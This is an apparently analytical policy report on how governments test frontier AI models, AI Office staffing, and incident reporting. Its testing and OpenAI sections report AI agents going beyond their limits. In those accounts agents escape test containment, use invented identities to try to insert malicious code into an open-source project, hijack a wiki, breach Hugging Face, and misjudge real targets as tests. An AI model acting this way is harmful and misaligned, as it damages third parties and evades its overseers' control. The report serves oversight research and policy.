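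Voluntary agreements have given AISI deep access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations it had not made public, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers looked for ways around early safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to improve its defences. Companies may be less open about their failures. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office documents that it judged insufficient.

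Cooperation also suits a field without settled standards. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on did better than either trend predicted. A legislature that had written a pass mark into law in November would have relied on a forecast that was out of date within three months, whereas an institute can replace a test as soon as it becomes too easy.

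A government testing institute can also start work without waiting for a law. Britain set up its institute, AISI, in November 2023. The European Commission could not demand access to a model until August 2026, and by then AISI had been tracking models' hacking abilities for about three years.

### How AISI and CAISI work

AISI's founding paper said the institute would not be a regulator, would not label any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It tests leading models before and after release, does its own safety research, and reports to ministers and allied governments. The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to government computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

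It publishes research papers, a report on trends, some of its testing software and the results of selected evaluations. It initially planned to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, as the trade association techUK (2024) reported. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them, as companies can with China's public pass marks. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the tests.

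CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. The Trump administration later renegotiated them to reflect its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

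Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would block for customers. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

The public learns little from this work. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

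The White House has been just as secretive about its voluntary framework for testing advanced models. When it announced on 3 August that the framework was final, it did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. People outside government therefore cannot tell what a model has to do to pass the tests, or whether it can fail them.

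### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows what an institute can find out. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. One is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

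Each of those challenges tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack on a company can involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look at the network to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

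AISI concluded from these results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the test network, which had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Scores were still rising when the model reached AISI's limit on computing use, so an attacker who could pay for more computing might do better.

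Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones may be luck. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

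The evaluation gave governments and companies an independent measurement within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and advice such as installing security updates promptly. It did not examine whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop a criminal from using those abilities.

Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026 AISI ran hacking tests with internet access and without the developers' safeguards. Ticong reports that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to win over a maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

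AISI then recreated the episode in simulations to find out why it happened. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. A public body that tests dangerous models needs the same kind of containment it would expect of a developer, which AISI lacked in July.

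### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The two-page document says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports:

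1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

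The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which the White House lists under SpaceX. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, although both signed the EU's Code of Practice and Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs the project. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, at the start of a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models.

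The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
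| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, in the wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their other promises are firmer but easy to keep. A company has to hire its auditor by December 31, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards", so weak standards would meet the deadline as well as strict ones. OpenAI and Anthropic already use outside evaluators and may have little left to do by December.

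The accord creates no legal duties and no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The administration may also be moving away from relying on goodwill alone, because the task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

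### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that comparable US organisations did get access.

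As with the previous pair of models, Anthropic released a more restricted version, Claude Fable 5.1, to the public. AISI had a particular reason to want access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1, because it had just seen Mythos 5 attack a real software project. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's simulations Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI could not check that improvement before release, when safeguards are easiest to change.

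Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. In its launch announcement, it said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access. The British government avoided criticising the company. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release days earlier.

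Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision a "worrying precedent", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing.

On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released several more models that AISI had not tested before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A US official told Politico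 that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier, so either the US had finished testing that model quickly or the policy was newer than the official implied.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. In about six weeks AISI had lost early access to some of the most important new models and apparently regained the right to ask for it, without any change in the law. Newton-Rex is right that the institute depends on other people's permission, but a British testing law might not have solved the problem. Mythos 5.1 was not available to anyone in Britain, and a US company facing a British law and a conflicting White House request would have been under pressure to follow the White House.

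### How companies kept earlier promises

The 2026 accord has a precedent in the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, under President Biden. These included outside testing of their models and protection of model weights against theft. Sixteen companies had joined by 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

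The average score was just over half, and OpenAI did best with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores were based on public evidence, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. The figures therefore probably understate what companies did, but the public could not tell a careful company from a careless one. The new accord could leave the public still unable to tell, since it sends the auditor's reports to the company's own board.

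At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and twelve did. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not said how much risk they would accept or what abilities in a model would make them pause development. The criteria were demanding and the companies had never agreed to meet them, so a company with a low score could still have kept its promise to publish a framework.

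## Can public authorities hire enough experts?

To check a company's safety claims, an authority needs people who can run their own tests on a model and notice what the company's tests left out. Few people can do this, and developers pay them very well. Supporters of public supervision think governments can hire enough of them, given money and flexible rules. Supporters of private auditing tend to doubt it, although Ball bases his argument more on money and technology than on recruitment. The EU's AI Office and Britain's AISI have both been hiring for more than two years, with quite different results.

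### How many people work at the AI Office

In May 2024 the Commission said that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took about two years to reach that number. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, counted about 85 staff in December 2024 in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). By mid-2025 the office had more than 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. That autumn it had more than 125 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to more than 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the number was just over 140, according to Agence Europe.

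These totals don't show how many people work on supervision, because the office also promotes AI in robotics, health care and industry, and the European Commission counts administrative assistants and economists. Two of the office's six units do most of the work of enforcing the AI Act. One handles regulation and compliance. The other, the safety unit, examines how developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Together they had 71 people when enforcement began in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Voss had counted about 30 people working on the Act in December 2024, so this part of the office appears to have more than doubled.

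The safety unit alone had over 40 people in June 2026, most of them with technical backgrounds. The latest figure, about 40, comes from a New York Times article of 27 September cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure, 36, for the "evaluation unit". None of the six units has that name, so 36 is probably an older or narrower count of the safety unit. Headlines about a 36-person team therefore left out about half of the people who enforce the Act.

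### What slows hiring

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found that the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Even at the top of that range, someone earning $1 million a year would take a pay cut of almost 90%, though low taxes on EU salaries would offset a little of the loss. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales make it hard to offer more.

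Good candidates also have to wait. In July 2026 the Commission advertised about 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units, with start dates during 2027. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), applicants fill in a form by 8 September and register separately in the EU's recruitment database. When a post becomes vacant, officials search the applications for the best matches and may ask those candidates to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Even someone who applied on the last day and started at the beginning of 2027 would wait almost four months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs in the meantime.

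The contracts are not very attractive. They last one year at first and can be extended to a total of six. The Commission may also postpone or cancel the recruitment, because the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and the long-term budget that follows. A specialist with a permanent job would have to give it up for a one-year contract, and the office would lose experienced staff after six years unless it found them another kind of post.

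Applicants to the AI Office must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. There is also unwritten pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which Baneth attributes to politics. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the pool of AI experts with a European nationality is very small. Many of them have moved to the United States for higher pay, and others prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam, which have more AI companies and laboratories than Brussels, where the AI Office's jobs are.

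Two senior posts at the European Commission's AI Office stayed empty for more than a year. The safety unit had no head from the office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked on digital policy for two decades (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until August 2026, as enforcement began.

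Petropoulos and Reddel warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that without a well-qualified adviser the office would struggle to attract other scientists. They wanted the Commission to look outside its own staff, which it eventually did. But most of the safety unit's current staff joined before Abate was appointed, so he had little chance to influence their hiring.

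The office has still attracted some strong people. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and early recruits to its safety unit included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and Simon Möller from Google. Some experts will accept lower pay to do this work, but the obstacles mean that fewer of them join and that those who do start later.

### Why Britain hired faster

AISI had more than 150 staff in December 2024, by Voss's count, and around 250 by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It added roughly 100 people in eight months, while the AI Office added about 55 in a year and a half. AISI's recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

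Several features of AISI's design probably helped:

- It can pay more than the civil service normally does.
- It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.
- Ministers freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to a start-up within government.
- It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer cites.

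Britain did all of this at once, so it is hard to tell which feature mattered most. High pay cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI's current budget of £66 million a year comes to £264,000 for each of 250 staff and has to cover other expenses as well as salaries. AISI can match seven-figure pay for a few people at most. The nationality rule looks more important, given how few European experts there are. London also has more AI researchers than Brussels.

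AISI had an easier task in one respect because it has no law to enforce. It needs fewer people to prepare legal cases, and its researchers can spend more time on research. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Both stayed in government, which suggests that conditions at the AI Office were part of the reason they left, though two departures are weak evidence.

AISI's growth is good evidence that governments can recruit this kind of expert, but weaker evidence that a regulator can, especially one bound by EU staff rules.

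### How many would be enough

Voss wanted the two enforcement units to have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. He was asking for the same staffing as the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, which Virkkunen had promised 200 people by that date, and did not estimate the work task by task. If the Commission fills all 40 posts it advertised for 2027 and nobody leaves, the two units will have 111 people, a little over half his target, two years after his deadline.

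The think tank Pour Demain has proposed having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that it did so after finding the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article that puts the current staff at 36. Growing from 36 in mid-2026 to 160 by the end of 2030 would mean adding about 28 people a year. The 2027 recruitment would be fast enough if every post went to model supervision, but some will go to lawyers and paralegals who deal with other parts of the Act.

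The table compares the AI Office's staff with the number of companies to supervise, which neither proposal uses as a starting point. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and adding some from Europe and China gives perhaps 10 to 20 providers of models with systemic risk. The table shows how many staff the office has per provider and how many it would need to give each provider a team of 15 to 20, like the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks.

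| Providers | Safety staff per provider (40 in total) | Staff of both units per provider (71 in total) | Staff needed for teams of 15 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 150 to 200 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 225 to 300 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 300 to 400 |

Giving each of ten providers a supervisory team the size of the Federal Reserve's would take about as many people as Pour Demain and Voss proposed. With more providers, even their targets would be too low.

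A smaller team might be enough for an AI developer, which has far fewer staff and separate businesses to examine than a large bank. But bank supervisors inherited methods that took decades to develop, while the AI Office's specialists have to design tests as well as run them. Those specialists also can't spend all their time on these providers, because the AI Office deals with other model developers and now supervises many AI systems.

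That last duty is fairly new. Under the EU's revision of its digital laws, the office oversees AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. In November 2025 the Commission planned to hire 53 people for this work and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). So some of the new staff will do new work rather than relieve the people who supervise models.

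AI Founders predicts that a team this small will act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. The first requests for information covered more companies than that prediction suggests. But sending the same questions to 30 companies takes much less work than testing their answers.

### National authorities and private testers

The 27 EU countries also need experts to supervise AI systems, and several governments were late even to appoint the authorities that will do it. The Commission has acknowledged that enforcement depends on these authorities having adequate resources. In a letter published by epicenter.works, civil-society groups warned that badly funded authorities cannot carry out their legal duties. If each country hired just five AI specialists, they would need 135 people, more than three times the staff of the AI Office's safety unit. Inspecting a hiring tool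 takes less specialised knowledge than testing a frontier model, but many of the same people could do either job.

Private auditing would not remove the shortage. Christoph describes the safety unit as small and the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models as "thinner still". METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI each have six people. If 15 developers each had a year-round team of that size, they would need 90 people, the same number as AISI's technical staff in August 2025.

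Private groups have an advantage in hiring because they can pay what they like, recruit in any country and make an offer within days. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend a combined total of at least $400 million a year on outside evaluation. That money could pay to train new evaluators, but in the short run it may also draw people away from public authorities, which cannot raise their offers in response.

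### Ways to fill the gap

Governments could charge the companies they supervise. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to pay the Commission an annual fee for their supervision. If the AI Office hired 100 more specialists at a total cost of €200,000 a year each, the bill would be €20 million a year, or about €1.3 million for each of 15 providers, which is trivial for a company such as Google. A fee would protect the posts from cuts in the EU budget, but it would not change the pay scales or the citizenship rule.

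Secondments are quicker than the AI Office's slow hiring process. A national government can lend the office an expert for a few years, and the office has recruited people this way since 2024, but the national authority then has one expert fewer. Secondments from companies would bring in people who know the latest models, but would make the office somewhat less independent.

The AI Office can also pay others to do the testing. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The Commission divided it into six contracts averaging about €1.5 million each. Contracting avoids several hiring obstacles because contractors can recruit people of any nationality at market pay. But the office still needs enough experts of its own to specify the tests and recognise poor work, and the contractors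 recruit from the same small pool.

Sharing institutes would reduce the number of experts needed more than any of these options, because many authorities can use the same test. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already helps the part of the Commission that includes the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Claude Mythos Preview. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea also belong to an international network that is developing common methods for evaluating models. Authorities can share methods more easily than results, since companies may let one government see a model and refuse another.

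Officials could use AI models to do some of the reading, for example to compare a company's safety report with thousands of pages of test records and list the discrepancies. This would help a small team most with routine work. A supervisor would have to be careful about using a developer's own model to check that developer, and someone would still have to decide whether a discrepancy mattered.

### What the 2027 recruitment could settle

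The 40 posts planned for 2027 are a fair test of whether the AI Office can grow under its current rules. If the EU funds all of them and many stay empty, that will be strong evidence that the rules deter the people the office needs. If the EU cuts the posts from its budget, the shortage will be a political choice and will show little about the supply of experts. The Commission would also need to publish how long each appointment took and how many of the new staff can evaluate a model, because filling the posts with lawyers would not improve the office's ability to test models.

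Keeping experts matters as much as hiring them. A team that hires 40 people in a year and loses 30 to industry grows by only 10, and it has spent much of that year training people who left.

The quality of the work is a better measure than either number. The AI Office would answer many critics if it evaluated a frontier model mainly with its own staff and found a serious fault that the developer had missed or not disclosed. AISI has already measured dangerous abilities in models independently, so a public body can do the technical work. Private auditors should face the same test, starting with how many developers they can examine at once and how many of their own vacancies they fill.

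## Can authorities find out what developers know?

More staff would help an authority understand what a developer shows it, but the developer would still choose much of what to show. An authority can lack a fact for three different reasons:

- The company knows the fact and has not passed it on. One of its teams may have seen a model get onto the internet during a test that should have kept it offline.
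- Nobody has run the test that would reveal it, such as a test of whether a new model can break into a hospital's network.
- No existing test could reveal it. Researchers cannot yet say, for instance, whether a training method will make next year's models hide their mistakes.

Reporting duties and fines can get a company to disclose what it already knows. To learn what only a test would reveal, an authority needs access to the model and people able to test it. When no test can answer a question, demanding more documents achieves little, and officials have to decide how much risk to accept until the research improves.

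### When hiding a problem pays

A simple condition from the economics of law enforcement shows when a company has a reason to report a problem. Let p be the chance that the authority discovers the concealment, F the fine that follows, and G the company's gain from keeping quiet. Concealment does not pay when

p × F > G.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion finds a dangerous fault in a model it is about to release. Reporting the fault would delay the release and cost the company €150 million. The AI Act caps the fine at 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If the company expects the maximum fine, hiding the fault saves money on average only when the chance of discovery is below 150 ÷ 600, or one in four.

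Few companies would expect the maximum fine. If a company expected half of it, the chance of discovery would have to exceed one in two to deter it. If the early release were worth €700 million, no fine under the cap could deter the company, even if the Commission were certain to find out. A recall might, because it would take away the gain.

The condition also assumes that a company can report a fault without being punished for it. Suppose an honest report would lead to a €150 million fine for the fault. Hiding it would then save €300 million, and even with the maximum fine for concealment, the chance of discovery would have to exceed one in two to deter the company. Leniency towards companies that report faults can therefore matter as much as heavy fines for concealment. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting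 a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm compares this with data breaches under the GDPR, where a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that the Commission has yet to show it will keep to the principle.

A company caught hiding a fault may also lose customers and staff and face lawsuits, which makes concealment less attractive. But the managers who decide to keep quiet may be unaffected, since a fine can come years later, after they have collected their bonuses and left.

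A company can only report what it has noticed. Heavy fines for concealment could discourage it from looking for problems, because it cannot conceal information it never recorded. The Commission's guidance is meant to prevent this. As act legal explains, the Commission expects providers to track relevant information before anything goes wrong, since they may otherwise have lost or overwritten the evidence by the time they recognise an incident.

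### Five months to see Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model outperformed most people at finding and exploiting security flaws. Britain's AISI tested it that month, but no EU body had access.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools and asked for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said once the AI Office's powers began in August, the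 Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic in person for access to its Mythos model (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations test Mythos before a wider release (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

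ENISA still could not use the model. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU first had to set up secure access, and it began negotiating the terms with Anthropic. Then, on 12 June, the US order against foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for everyone. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes this as the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had often worried about.

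The US lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but Techzine reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. The next day the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had not yet led to "effective access" and said it would intensify the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

On 10 September, the Commission announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). This was five months after Anthropic's first announcement and more than five weeks after the AI Office gained the power to demand access. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days before the Commission's announcement. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sooner, within about a week of its release.

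Anthropic's reluctance explains only part of the delay. The company took about eight weeks to agree to give ENISA access, and the delay continued for more than fourteen weeks after that. During those fourteen weeks, the EU had to arrange secure access, and the US government first cut off foreigners' access and then kept Mythos 5 within the United States. A legal right to access would have helped most in April and May. But that right could not have given ENISA a secure place to run the model, and a threatened fine would have pressured Anthropic to share the model while the US government forbade it to.

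The Commission has not said whether its August powers made a difference. No one has said whether ENISA is testing Mythos 5 with its safeguards on or off, which could greatly affect the results. ENISA cannot order a developer to change a model, so it will have to pass anything it finds to the AI Office.

The EU is trying to reduce its own part of the delay. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are building a secure platform for testing models, which should be ready by the end of 2026, according to Techzine. The European Commission (2026) also plans an EU evaluation capacity that would start work in 2027 and support the AI Office, and is writing guidance with ENISA on how European organisations can access advanced models.

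### Three incidents at OpenAI

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got onto the internet without permission, used outside websites for their own purposes and broke into another company's systems. Three of these incidents became public between July and September, each in a different way.

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In early July, related activity caused an outage, and the company opened a security investigation. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' messages or did not understand what they meant, so testing resumed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, staff linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21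 July. It also reported the incident to the AI Office.

**The German wiki.** From May, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers. Its moderator began deleting pages in June. Outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reporting that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks. Four people told Reuters that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and confirmed its role in the incident the next day.

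**RubyGems.** On 12 May, a member of the security team at RubyGems, a public library of software packages, announced "a major malicious attack" and said the site had stopped accepting new accounts. Four months later, three researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, who had also worked on the wiki report, published evidence that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, reports that the researchers said OpenAI had not told RubyGems. OpenAI was still investigating on 15 September, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*. OpenAI has since said that its agents used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

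| | Hugging Face | German wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside OpenAI noticed a problem | By 16 July | June | 12 May |
| OpenAI staff knew | Early signs in late May, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Weeks before 4 September | OpenAI has not said |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 4 September, from researchers and Reuters | September, from researchers |
| Commission received a formal report | Yes | Accounts conflict | Not by 18 September |

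News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of the German wiki to the Commission. On 7 September, Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* said that the Commission had received a report about it. Fortune (2026) and Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) said the same, and added that the Commission would not disclose when the report had arrived. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack and not the wiki hijacking.

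More outlets support the first version, but they all relied on remarks the Commission made that Monday. Regnier may have been talking about the Hugging Face report when journalists asked him about the wiki, or Euractiv may be wrong. There is no such doubt about RubyGems, because a Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

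In all three cases, someone outside OpenAI had seen that something was wrong before the company acknowledged its part. The wiki's moderator and the RubyGems team could see the damage but not who was responsible. OpenAI had records that could have shown who was, if someone had searched them with the right question in mind. There may be more such cases. According to Reuters, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 other undisclosed sites that the agents had used between May and July.

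### The duty to report

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider whose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay" and describe possible measures to correct it. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Fortune puts the deadline for the most severe incidents at two days.

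These deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. If OpenAI became aware of the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, when staff made the connection, it had until 25 July. A company that monitors its models badly may become aware of an incident much later, and its deadline is then later too.

The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

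- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Thousands of unwanted posts on a little-used wiki probably meet none of these tests. OpenAI made a similar point on 5 September, in a statement quoted in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company had traditionally treated misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) as a research question to discuss in publications such as system cards. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it quickly, but saw the wiki as another example of misalignment, similar to ones it had already described. OpenAI said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't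 look like a security incident.

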